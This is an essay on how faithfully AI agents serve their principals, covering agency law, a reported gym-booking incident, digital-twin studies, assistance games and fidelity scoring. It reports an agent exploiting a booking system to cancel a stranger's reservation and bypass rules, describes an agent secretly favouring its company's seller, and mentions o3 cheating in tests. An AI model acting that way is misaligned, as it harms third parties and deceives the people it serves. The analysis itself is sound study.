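Suppose you tell your agent to send a document by overnight mail without saying which service to use. The agent may choose one, because it has what lawyers call implied authority to do whatever it reasonably understands the task to require. If you had named FedEx, obedience would require it to use FedEx.

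Riedl and Desai then add that the document has to arrive by 10 a.m. and that the agent may spend up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. They think an agent that chose UPS would probably be acting reasonably, given recent problems with the mail. An agent that spent $150 would have exceeded its authority and might have to pay the extra $50 itself.

An agent's authority determines who is to blame, but not whether the principal got what she meant. She may have written "$100" only because she assumed that no courier charged more, and would gladly have paid $500 to get the document there on time. In that case, the agent who spent $150 served her purpose without authority. The economist's agent, by contrast, had implied authority to write either draft, because it could reasonably understand "review" in either sense. If she complained about the pitch, it could fairly reply that it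 had stayed within its instructions, but she would still have a pitch she didn't want.

An agent must also be loyal to its principal, acting for her benefit and putting her interests ahead of its own. If you send someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he can't bill you for the full amount and keep the difference. Riedl and Desai point out that this duty partly replaces a specification, because the principal doesn't have to list every way an agent might take advantage of her.

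One worry about loyalty in AI agents is that the company running the agent may have interests of its own. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the $450 one because the company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction, and the buyer may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. The purchase is both disloyal and unfaithful, since almost any buyer would say, if asked, that she wanted the lower price.

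But an agent can also be disloyal and still produce faithful output. If two shops sell the same item at $425 and the agent picks the one that pays its maker a commission, the buyer gets exactly what she intended. Courts would still fault a human agent who profited from his position like this. The economist's agent might likewise cite one publisher's journals when several papers would serve equally well. Nothing in her two pages would be wrong, and comparing them with her intent would not reveal the arrangement.

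Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as if it were a human agent. People who exceed their authority risk damages or even prison, which helps deter them, but a program faces no such risk. Riedl and Desai also observe that agency law covers the third parties an agent deals with, whom computer scientists have mostly left out of their theories.

### The pilates waitlist

One of those outsiders was on the waiting list for a pilates class in Melbourne. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, reports that a man there was using OpenClaw, a tool that lets people give an AI model tasks through WhatsApp. He had already used it for his email and restaurant bookings. In April he asked it to book his gym classes, and it bypassed the gym's rules and booked him in months ahead.

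He then asked whether the agent could move him up the waitlist for an upcoming class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) distinguishes this request from the "innocuous" first one. The agent discovered that the booking system let any user cancel anyone's reservation, and cancelled a stranger's.

Some retellings make the incident sound worse than it was. Schneier and Raghavan write that the agent got someone into a full class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. But according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, it removed one person from the waitlist, and its user moved from fourth place to third. The agent described the removal as a test. When the user asked it to put the person back, it couldn't, so he had it report the flaw to the software's provider.

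The story depends on the user's own account. Many readers were suspicious because he sells AI products to businesses, and he has since deleted his blog post about the incident. But agents clearly can do this sort of thing, and the case is useful for separating wrongs that people often confuse.

If the agent was unfaithful to him, the lack of explicit approval can't be the reason. An agent that picks a courier also takes an action its instructions don't set out, and nobody minds. The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), thought the incident showed a conflict with the user's intention, and described the removal as achieving his task "in an unintended way that the user didn’t explicitly approve". In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly says that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their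 instructions don't set out.

A better test is whether he would have said no if asked. He says he never intended to cancel anyone's place. People do say such things after a story gets out, but he also asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, to his own disadvantage. If we believe him, the cancellation was unfaithful in the same way as teaching the children to gamble with dice.

His request was careless, though. Nobody moves up a queue unless someone ahead leaves or drops back. He may have hoped that the agent would find a vacancy or some ordinary way to ask for priority, or he may not have thought about the other people at all.

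The advance bookings look different because the agent told him that it had manipulated the system to get them. The reports don't mention any objection from him, and he next asked for more. If he was content with those bookings, the agent was faithful to him, though it was unfair to everyone who waited for booking to open.

The case may not have been an alignment failure in Christiano's sense, although Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor quoted by Information Age, called it a "textbook alignment failure". If the agent took "move me up" to include removing people, it made the same sort of mistake as the assistant with the apples, but with worse consequences. The user wrote that the bot was helpful and "was not malicious".

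One could still call the agent misaligned by counting the stranger as someone it ought to have served. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) allows for this, since an AI system's principals can include people it affects as well as those who use it, and a system can perform almost perfectly for one group at the expense of another. That is a sensible way to judge a booking agent that thousands of people might use.

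Good conduct would be a poor measure of fidelity. Suppose the user had written, "Cancel someone if you have to." An agent that refused would be treating the stranger properly but failing to do what its user meant. A score that combined conduct and fidelity might be the same for this agent as for one that cancelled the booking, so readers couldn't tell which had happened. It is clearer to call the refusal unfaithful but right. Riedl and Desai note that a principal's authority never overrides the law, so a human agent given the same orders would also have had to refuse anything illegal. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse such requests.

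### Whether agents should simply do as people intend

If fidelity and good conduct can conflict, it matters how much fidelity developers build into an agent. In June 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak published *Machines of Faithful Obedience* on his blog, Windows on Theory. The essay opens with the view that scientific and technological progress has been overwhelmingly good, despite some ill effects.

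Obedience can be defended without this optimism. If an agent carries out the economist's decisions, she can see how they turn out and change them. If it acts on its own idea of what is good for her, or for economics, she has to persuade it before she gets her review. The same model may be working for millions of other people, so any mistake in its idea of the good would affect all of them. Obedience also keeps a person answerable for what happens, which is important because no court can punish the agent.

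An obedient agent doesn't have to take people literally. It can ask what the economist meant, tell her about the rival team and refuse to break the law, as long as it leaves the remaining decisions to her.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that serving people's intentions is itself dangerous. By agency they mean, roughly, people's power to control their own goals and futures. Their objection is that people form their goals under many influences, and a powerful AI that advises them would be one more. Researchers who want AI to follow human intent usually treat that intent as fixed and external to the system.

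Such an AI can satisfy a person by changing the world to suit what she wants or by changing what she wants to suit what is easy to provide. Mitelut and colleagues argue that unless its training penalizes the second method, the AI will tend towards it, because a person with fewer and simpler wants is easier to satisfy. It can do this without lying to her or seeking power. Each recommendation removes a few options from consideration, until she is choosing from a very short list but feels as free as ever.

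Mitelut and colleagues tested parts of this in simulations, with simple learning agents that recommended actions to simulated people. The agents were truthful and never coerced anyone, but chance biases in their recommendations could still grow. When the agents could affect people's values, they sometimes changed those values drastically, even though their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences in the model. The result shows that the mechanism can work in a simple model, but not how far real people would drift. The researchers say they are more concerned with superhuman systems than with today's helpful chatbots.

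Mitelut and colleagues want developers to treat preserving people's agency as a separate and primary goal, with its own penalty for any loss. A defender of obedience can answer that people want to stay in control of their lives, so an agent that truly served their intent would protect their agency too. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and say it isn't enough.

I agree that an unstated wish gives poor protection here. An agent might weaken the economist's wish to think for herself, and once that wish is gone, an agent that serves her intent has no reason to protect it. For a single task, a simple fix is to compare the review with what she intended when she gave the instruction, so that the agent gains nothing by changing her mind afterwards. But she will give another instruction next year, and by then the reviews the agent has written for her may have strongly shaped her idea of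 a good one.

The problem with the alternative is that, according to Mitelut and colleagues, AI systems rather than people must increasingly judge whether people are losing agency. They even suggest that an AI that chose goals for people might be safer than one that pursued the goals people choose. Someone who favours obedience would object that this gives up the control it was meant to preserve. An agent might refuse to write the economist's review on the grounds that doing so would reduce her independence, and she would have no say in the decision.

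Their best answer is that she can't be the judge either. They draw on research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that the feeling of being in control can be manipulated and can persist after the control is gone. If so, asking her whether she still makes her own decisions won't settle much.

If an agent's drafts match what a person wants more and more closely over ten years, the agent may have learned what she likes, or she may have come to like what it writes. Fidelity scores would rise in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would need a record of what she wanted before she started using the agent, such as the reviews she used to write herself.

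## Whether a faithful agent should think as the person does

The economist's agent could also imitate her old reviews. It could learn which studies she cites, what she thinks of them and how she likes to end, and then write the review she would have written. On this view, called the replica standard, an agent is faithful to the extent that it reproduces its principal's judgement.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to decide what she meant by "review". If the agent makes every choice as she would, it will produce the two pages she would have written. But this differs from matching her intent, because she may have handed over the work hoping for something better.

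The standard can also be more or less demanding. Suppose she leaves out a study of fast-food restaurants because its sample is small. An agent matches her answer if it also leaves the study out. It matches her reasons only if it does so because the sample is small. It matches how her judgement changes if, like her, it would put the study back once the researchers had collected a larger sample.

### Matching answers

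*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) argues that an AI system that adapts to a person for long enough can become part of how that person thinks. The paper therefore needs a test for when the system performs the same function as the mind. Matching outputs isn't enough, according to Zhao, because a lookup table with the correct output for every input observed so far would pass without having any cognitive structure. The simplest replica of the economist, a table of her verdicts on every paper she has read, would match those verdicts but be useless for a paper she hasn't read.

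Zhao therefore requires three things of the system:

- Judges who don't know the source can't tell its outputs from the person's.
- It handles new cases appropriately, at a rate comparable to the person's own consistency on new cases.
- Its internal representations have the same structure as the person's thinking, so that if she considers two options similar, it represents them as similar.

The second requirement is enough to rule out the table. The third matters to Zhao because the theory is about minds. Someone who only wants a grant review has less reason to insist on it, but meeting it could still be useful evidence. No test can cover every paper the agent might encounter, and an agent that groups studies as the person does is more likely to treat a new one as they would.

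### How often people agree with themselves

Zhao measures the system against the person's own consistency because people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the economist sorts 100 abstracts into those she would cite and those she wouldn't, and sorts them again two weeks later. She makes the same choice for 80, and an agent agrees with her first choices on 68. Counting all 32 disagreements against the agent would be harsh, since she disagreed with her own first choices 20 times.

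The usual correction is to divide the agent's agreement with the person by the person's agreement with herself:

normalised score = 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85

A score of 1 means that the agent predicts her answers as well as she repeats them.

Her self-consistency limits how high an agent can score on any measure of this kind. On the 20 abstracts where she changed her choice, any answer the agent gives will match her choice on one occasion and differ from it on the other. Averaged over both occasions, no agent can agree with her more than 90% of the time.

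An agent that reached this limit would have a normalised score of 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.13, so the score can exceed 1. An agent can predict the person better than she predicts herself if it captures her settled views and ignores her lapses, such as rejecting the abstract because she was tired.

The division can also hide a low match rate. On questions with many possible answers, if a person repeats herself 40% of the time and an agent matches her 34% of the time, the result is also 0.85, although the agent is wrong about most of what she said. The division also treats every change in her answers as noise. If she changed her choices because she had read a good critique in the meantime, her second answers are better evidence of what she thinks now.

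This form of the score comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about subjects ranging from their life stories to their views on current issues. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The people and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the people answered them again two weeks later. On average, the simulations matched 68.85% of a person's answers and the people repeated 81.25% of their own, which gives a score of 0.85.

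That is impressive for a model that had no access to the person's answers to those questions, but much of the score doesn't depend on knowing the individual. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the answers, and subtracting that from both percentages leaves about 42 and 54 points, a ratio of 0.77.

### What later studies of digital twins found

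Researchers often call a model of this kind a digital twin. The largest test so far, reported by Peng, Gui and colleagues in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), was much less encouraging. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale, so a twin that chose 6 on a seven-point scale when the person chose 5 scored 0.83.

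| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra information about each person hardly improved the twins' accuracy, though it helped them rank people. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A twin given the extra information as well might predict 3 and 5, which is also off by one each time but puts the two people in the right order.

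The twins' answers were also closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to those of the people they were meant to represent. An agent with this weakness would write roughly the review any competent labour economist would write. It could agree with the economist on most points and still miss whatever is specific to her.

Newer models seem to do better at this. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the interviews and people's other survey answers. Among 200 participants, the simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, which knew nothing about anyone, 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. People agreed with themselves 80% of the time. But this test used survey questions, and the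 model had seen the same people's answers to other survey questions. When people played games for real money, none of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than assuming that everyone would behave like the average player.

Peng and colleagues found that their twins were too rational. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions in their revision, and interviews and survey answers reduced all of them except excessive rationality in the money games.

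Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, tested this with trick questions. One was how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27 cubic feet before realising that a hole contains no dirt. The researchers gave models descriptions of people with different levels of reflectiveness and had the models answer as those people would. Every character played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks, however unreflective it was supposed to be. Between 49% and 85% of the characters played by three other models got full marks, compared with under 10% of the 473 people in the study. The same models reproduced people's answers to personality questionnaires fairly well, so they could describe themselves as careless without making a careless person's mistakes.

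Weatherhead and colleagues rightly count this as a failure of fidelity in a simulated population, but few people would call an assistant unfaithful for doing arithmetic correctly.

### The same choice for different reasons

An agent can match a person's answers without matching the reasons behind them. In *What People Almost Did*, Kim and Boggust (2026) give the example of two teenagers who post nothing on social media. One wrote a post about having a bad day and deleted it for fear that friends would pass it on. The other never thought of posting. A simulation that predicts no posts is right about both, but a company that wanted to make posting feel safer would need to tell them apart.

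Kim and Boggust propose judging simulations by their "representational adequacy", meaning whether the reasons a simulated person gives match those that real members of the group would give in that situation. How closely the reasons must match depends on the use. A simulation might capture fear of gossip well enough for one study but be no help in another about addiction. Kim and Boggust leave open how to measure representational adequacy. Measuring it is hard because people have only partial access to their own reasons and may give the respectable ones, and a model's stated reasoning may have little to do with what produced its answer.

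A small study of sunscreen buyers shows how matching a person's answers can differ from matching their reasons. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, had 94 women in India rate three imaginary products and explain each rating. The researchers coded whether considerations such as price, safety or trust in the product's claims counted for or against buying it. Adding these reasons to each woman's background and the product description improved predictions of how much she wanted to buy each product. Reasons generated by language models sounded plausible but often just echoed the product description. The women wrote their explanations after rating the products, so some may be after-the-fact justifications.

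*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found something similar when models explained preferences between designs. It reports that many explanations read like impersonal guidelines, and that the models missed the subjective reasons why people preferred one wording to another. An agent could likewise miss the economist's reasons for choosing her sources, citing a study because of the claims of importance in its abstract when she cites it because she trusts the data.

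Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, tried to build the link between inner states and behaviour into a simulated computer user. COGENT has separate modules for perception, memory, mental state and choice of action, so that a rise in frustration, for instance, can lead the simulated user to ask for help. It exactly predicted 59.8% of 1,208 actions that people had taken in 100 recorded desktop tasks, compared with 53.7% for the same language model simply prompted to act like a user.

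COGENT's action sequences were also closer to people's when it carried out 43 tasks by itself. But people differ from one another, so the researchers divided each gap between agent and people by the average difference between people on the same task. This is like dividing by self-consistency, except that it compares different people. COGENT's advantage was then no longer statistically significant, and it was still about twice as far from people as they were from each other.

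COGENT's inner states only partly matched people's. Chi and colleagues compared seven of them, including effort, frustration and sleepiness, with reports from 42 people. COGENT largely reproduced which states were most strongly related, but not how strongly. Its states were less clearly linked to behaviour. When people felt more time pressure, they switched less between mouse and keyboard. COGENT tended to switch more, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. People who reported more effort made more decisions, and COGENT showed the same tendency, but again the result was unclear. These figures come from a single simulated run of 55 tasks, so a longer test might find the links. For now, COGENT's success at predicting actions doesn't show that it acts from states like a person's.

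### Matching how judgements change

Another way to find the reasoning behind a person's answers is to change the facts and see what she says next. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term reasoning fidelity for how well an agent can build and later revise a chain of beliefs as people do when they reason about causes. It has three properties. Traceability means someone can inspect the steps by which the agent reached a view. Counterfactual adaptability means the view changes predictably when the circumstances do. Motif compositionality means the agent reuses the same pieces of causal reasoning in different subjects. For example, if the economist distrusts small samples in studies of jobs, her agent should distrust them in studies of shift times too.

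Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with an interview about surveillance cameras. The interviewee says that people worry less about privacy when they know how their data will be used. The researchers turn such remarks into a diagram of causes and effects, then ask what would happen if the cameras' operators became much more open. In the example, the probability of concern about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposition to surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2. These numbers only illustrate how the method would work. The researchers propose a benchmark for reasoning fidelity but report no results from it, so it is unclear whether people's real changes of mind follow such diagrams.

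One might object that people aren't this orderly, since they contradict themselves and often find reasons for a decision after making it. Li and colleagues reply that they don't demand perfect logic. A person's contradictions usually have a history, such as conflicting loyalties, and a faithful simulation should reproduce how the person came to hold both views. They accept that people rationalise, but think these rationalisations still draw on memories and values in a way that a language model's need not.

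A simple version of this test for the economist's agent wouldn't need a diagram. Someone could tell both her and the agent that a well-known study contained a coding error and see whether both drop it, or tell them that the error didn't affect the findings and see whether both keep it. A table of her past verdicts would fail, as would an agent that had learned only that she likes the study. But self-consistency limits this test too, probably more severely, because she may never have considered such cases and may have to decide on the spot.

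### Leaving a group's decision unchanged

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind put an agent in a person's place and see whether anything changes, rather than comparing the two choice by choice. They call an exact copy both "too strong" and "too weak" a standard for a representative. It is too strong because a representative doesn't have to reproduce details that make no difference, such as a person's spelling, and too weak because small differences between the copy and the original can grow as a discussion goes on.

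Their own standard compares the outcome of a group's decision when the real person takes part with the outcome when the agent takes their place, based on how much the participants would value each on average. The measure is the largest difference in that value across all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. If it is zero, the agent represents the person perfectly, whatever it said along the way.

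Jarrett and colleagues tried this on groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom who discussed political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group to agree on. Each person then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models on critiques by 1,828 people and tested them on discussions among 462 others, using the models' critiques in place of either one person's or everyone's.

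When models without this training wrote the critiques, the revised statements were worth significantly less to the participants. The trained models caused little or no loss, even when they replaced the whole group. However, these results rely on another model's estimates of how much people would agree with each statement. The researchers say human endorsement is the soundest basis for calling something a representative, but they didn't collect it. Participants also wrote their own opinions, which gave the agents a good deal of help from the start.

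An unchanged outcome can also mean that the person had no influence. In one discussion, a participant supported some tax on wealth but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point, but the smaller one wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. That critique doesn't represent the participant, but the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest, so replacing one person often made little difference. Replacing everyone is a better test because the mediator then has no critiques from participants to rely on.

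To run this test, the economist would send the panel her own review and the agent's, then compare the panel's decisions. If the panel hardly reads the reviews, either draft she might have received would pass. She would get the same grant with both, but the test would not measure whether the draft made her look impartial, which she also cared about.

### The studies the economist overlooks

Suppose the economist searches only economics journals, so her reviews never include the studies in which sociologists interviewed owners of small firms about what they do when the minimum wage goes up. Should her agent leave those studies out too?

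Under the strictest replica standard, a faithful agent should think as the person does. Suppose a researcher would ignore six of fifty candidate studies. An agent that includes those six but decides exactly as she would on the other 44 agrees with her 88% of the time, while an agent that also ignores the six scores 100%.

It seems wrong to prefer the second agent without knowing why she leaves these studies out. If she has never looked in sociology journals, she would probably agree to include them however the agent asked. Leaving them out would then reproduce her habit but not carry out her intention, which was to review the evidence. But she may know the studies well and think that what employers say in interviews is a poor guide to what they do. In that case, a review that relies on them presents a view she doesn't hold, under her name. Her old reviews look the same either way, so the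 agent can't learn her reason by studying them.

The argument for copying her judgement is strongest in the second case. She has to defend the review in an interview, which is easier if it reflects what she thinks. An agent that overrides her may also replace her judgement with its model's biases. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares models acting as delegates, which follow people's stated preferences, with models acting as trustees, which serve people's long-term interests. The trustees relied more on their default biases. If every applicant's agent relied on such biases, the panel would receive reviews with much the same opinions, most of them produced by a few AI companies' models.

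The argument for serving her purpose is that people delegate partly to escape their own limitations. If she often makes a mistake converting weekly hours to monthly ones, she doesn't want an agent that makes it too. A copied blind spot is also particularly hard to catch, because she checks the draft herself and will overlook the missing sociologists for the same reason she never cited them. Jarrett and colleagues warn that their representatives carry over people's biases in this way. They say they built the representatives for simulation and don't want them to replace people who are accountable for decisions.

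Dividing tasks by type can accommodate both arguments. Some tasks, such as converting hours or finding every study on a subject, have a right answer that doesn't depend on who asks, and the agent should do them as well as it can. Other tasks call for a particular person's judgement. A journal that asks the economist to referee a paper wants her opinion, as does a committee that gives her a vote. An agent acting for her in these cases should decide as she would, even when its own decision would be different. In a simulation meant to predict what she will do, it should also reproduce her mistakes.

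Her grant review includes both types of work. The agent can search for studies better than she does, so it should look in the sociology journals. How much the studies are worth is her judgement, so it should weigh them as she would, as far as it can tell. If it doesn't know whether she overlooks the interviews or distrusts them, it can leave them out of the two pages and tell her what it found.

This won't settle every case, because economists can also be wrong about how much interviews can show. Someone who puts her purpose first would point out that the panel may include a sociologist, who would notice the gap and mark her down. The agent should tell her that too. If she still wants the interviews left out, a faithful review leaves them out, even though it will probably be worse and she may lose the grant.

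## Defining fidelity as a number

A number for fidelity has to start from how much the economist values each possible result, whatever an expert would think of it. Call that value V, and let it reflect what she wanted when she gave the instruction. One way to score the agent is then:

fidelity = (V(result) − V(baseline)) ÷ (V(best) − V(baseline))

The result is the review she gets. The best is the option available to the agent that she would value most. The baseline is a result that deserves no credit, such as a blank page. An agent scores 1 if it does the best it could for her and 0 if it does no better than the baseline. Its regret is the gap between V(best) and V(result), which is the value she loses when the agent doesn't choose the best option. Researchers often use regret to score decisions that an AI makes for someone else, but the score defined here is not an established measure of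 cognitive fidelity.

Suppose she wants an even-handed survey and values it at 1, a draft that mixes survey and pitch at 0.8, the pitch alone at 0.2, and a blank page at 0. (All the values and probabilities for her review are invented to show the arithmetic.) With a blank page as the baseline, the mixed draft scores 0.8 and the pitch 0.2.

A blank page is a low baseline, though, because almost anything on the right topic beats it. Her baseline could instead be a draft from an agent that knew only the topic and the length. If that draft is worth 0.5 to her, the mixed draft scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and the pitch scores −0.6. The negative score means she would have been better off with an agent that knew nothing about her. Readers need to know which baseline a fidelity score uses to interpret it.

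### Best for this agent or best for anyone

"Best" could mean the best this agent could do or the best anyone could do. Suppose three agents write her review:

| Agent | Value of its draft | Best it could write | Best anyone could write | Fidelity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, understands her | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Strong, misreads her | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Weak, misreads her | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

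Fidelity here is the ratio of a draft's score to the score of the agent's own best draft, and capability is the ratio of that best score to the best anyone could achieve. Multiplying them gives the draft's score relative to the best anyone could write. The top two agents both get 0.6 on this combined measure, but telling them more about what she wants would improve only the strong agent's draft. Separating fidelity from capability therefore requires comparing each draft with the agent's own best.

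The drafts an agent could have written have to include any it could write if it knew exactly what she wanted. If they included only drafts that fit its own understanding of the request, an agent that misreads her would always score 1. A tester can estimate what an informed agent could achieve by giving a second copy of the agent a full account of her intent and asking her how much she values what it writes.

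That method fails for an agent that understands and cheats anyway, as o3 seems to have done in METR's tests. A second copy of such an agent would cheat too, so V(best) would be too low and the cheating would look faithful. The tester would need other evidence of the agent's ability, such as its best honest result over many attempts.

### Choosing a draft when the request has two readings

The agent doesn't know which review the economist wants. Suppose that, from her words and the rest of the application, it gives the even-handed reading a probability of 0.7 and the other reading 0.3. The expected value of a draft is its value under each reading, weighted by these probabilities:

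| Draft | Value if she wants a survey (0.7) | Value if she wants a pitch (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Pointed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.77 |

The even-handed draft is narrowly the best choice. The mixed draft would be best only if the agent were less sure and gave the even-handed reading a probability between one third and two thirds.

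The agent could also ask her which reading she meant. If one question settles that, the agent can write the right draft in either case, which is worth 1. Without the question, the expected value is 0.79, so the question is worth asking if the burden of answering it is less than 0.21. If a perfect review would save her five hours, 0.21 is about an hour of her time, so a question that takes a minute is well worth asking. A question about the percentage sign is worth nothing, because no answer would change how much she values the draft.

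The calculation changes if she will read the draft and send it back when it is wrong. She then has to correct the agent three times in ten if it writes the even-handed draft first, but has to answer a question every time if it asks first. Asking is better only if answering a question takes her less than three tenths of the effort of correcting a draft. This assumes that she notices the mistake, which is less likely when the draft is persuasive.

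Now suppose the agent doesn't ask and writes the even-handed draft, but she wanted the pitch. The draft is worth 0.3 to her, so it has low fidelity. But if the agent couldn't ask, say because she was on a flight and the deadline was that evening, it made the best choice its evidence allowed. An agent that wrote the pitch because its training rewarded exciting prose would have made a worse choice, since the pitch had an expected value of 0.44 and the even-handed draft had 0.79.

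So the draft and the choice need separate scores. One can score the choice by putting expected values into the same formula. With a blank page as the baseline, the even-handed draft scores 0.79 ÷ 0.79 = 1 as a choice, and the pitch scores 0.44 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.56. If the agent writes the pitch and by luck she wants it, the draft scores 1, but the choice still scores 0.56.

A tester could base these probabilities on what a reasonable person would take the instruction to mean. If the tester relied only on the agent's own probabilities, an agent with absurd beliefs could justify any choice. The tester should also count evidence the agent could easily have looked at, such as the rest of the application.

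Luck matters less over many tasks. If a thousand people send the economist's instruction and 700 of them want a survey, an agent that always writes a survey averages 0.79. No agent could beat that without asking what each person wants or finding more evidence, so a sensible agent can average 0.79 because the instruction is vague.

### Assistance games

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem as assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot has to work this out from what she does, and it has a reason to learn because it receives her actual reward.

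In one of their examples, the reward depends on how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Like the mixed draft, 50 of each is best only when the robot is unsure of her preference or she likes both about equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, once the robot has no more chances to learn, it should act as though her preference were the average of those it still considers possible.

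They also show that she shouldn't act as she would if she were alone. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she makes two staples, as she would by herself, the robot will conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The economist can do something similar by using a few more words in her instruction than seem necessary.

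Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure a robot's regret as the difference between the reward it would earn if it knew a person's goal and the reward it earns by acting on its best guess. In a simulated navigation task, the robot had less regret when the person chose a route to teach it about the map than when she went straight for the highest reward. Regret was also lowest when the robot assumed that she acted sensibly but imperfectly. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from her, and one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many goals for which the same route was best.

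*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model propose several things the user might mean and weigh them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. It asks a question only if doing so, after a penalty for the question and answer, is estimated to be better than acting immediately. Other methods ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most, which can lead them to ask about details that don't affect the result.

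In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a test of ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct an answer afterwards, and REVOIR was the only method that then needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the request as they had understood it.

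Language models played the users in these tests. Real people may give vaguer answers or lose patience. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose value comes from leading to a better one.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the computer game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant had to infer the intended house from what the player built. It reduced the number of building actions a simulated player took from about 200 to 158, and built 27% of the house. An assistant trained with the best version of a standard method built 7%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert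 human.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards answers that people approve of and so can reward misleading them. In an assistance game, misleading the player earns nothing, because the reward depends on the house. A computer can calculate that reward by counting the blocks in the wrong place. But the economist's review has no such count, so her approval may be the only reward available.

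The human's part in the game also affects what "best" means. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines assistance regret as the gap between what a human and assistant earn over many rounds and what the best pair of strategies would have earned. That pair includes the human's best way to signal what she wants. By this standard, the economist is responsible for some of the loss from the wrong draft, because she could have added "even-handed" to her instruction.

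A human and an assistant can provably learn to earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair would earn. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case. Ordinary requests may be much easier, since people and language models already share a language and don't have to invent one.

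### Comparing preferences instead of drafts

Another approach compares what the agent is trying to achieve with what the person wants, rather than examining the output. It represents each as a reward function, a rule that gives better outcomes or actions higher numbers.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why behaviour alone can mislead. Suppose a user ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, but the agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent chooses A, as the user would like. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, which the user likes least.

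For the economist, A could be the even-handed draft, B the mixed one and C the pitch:

| Draft | Her value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 | 1 |

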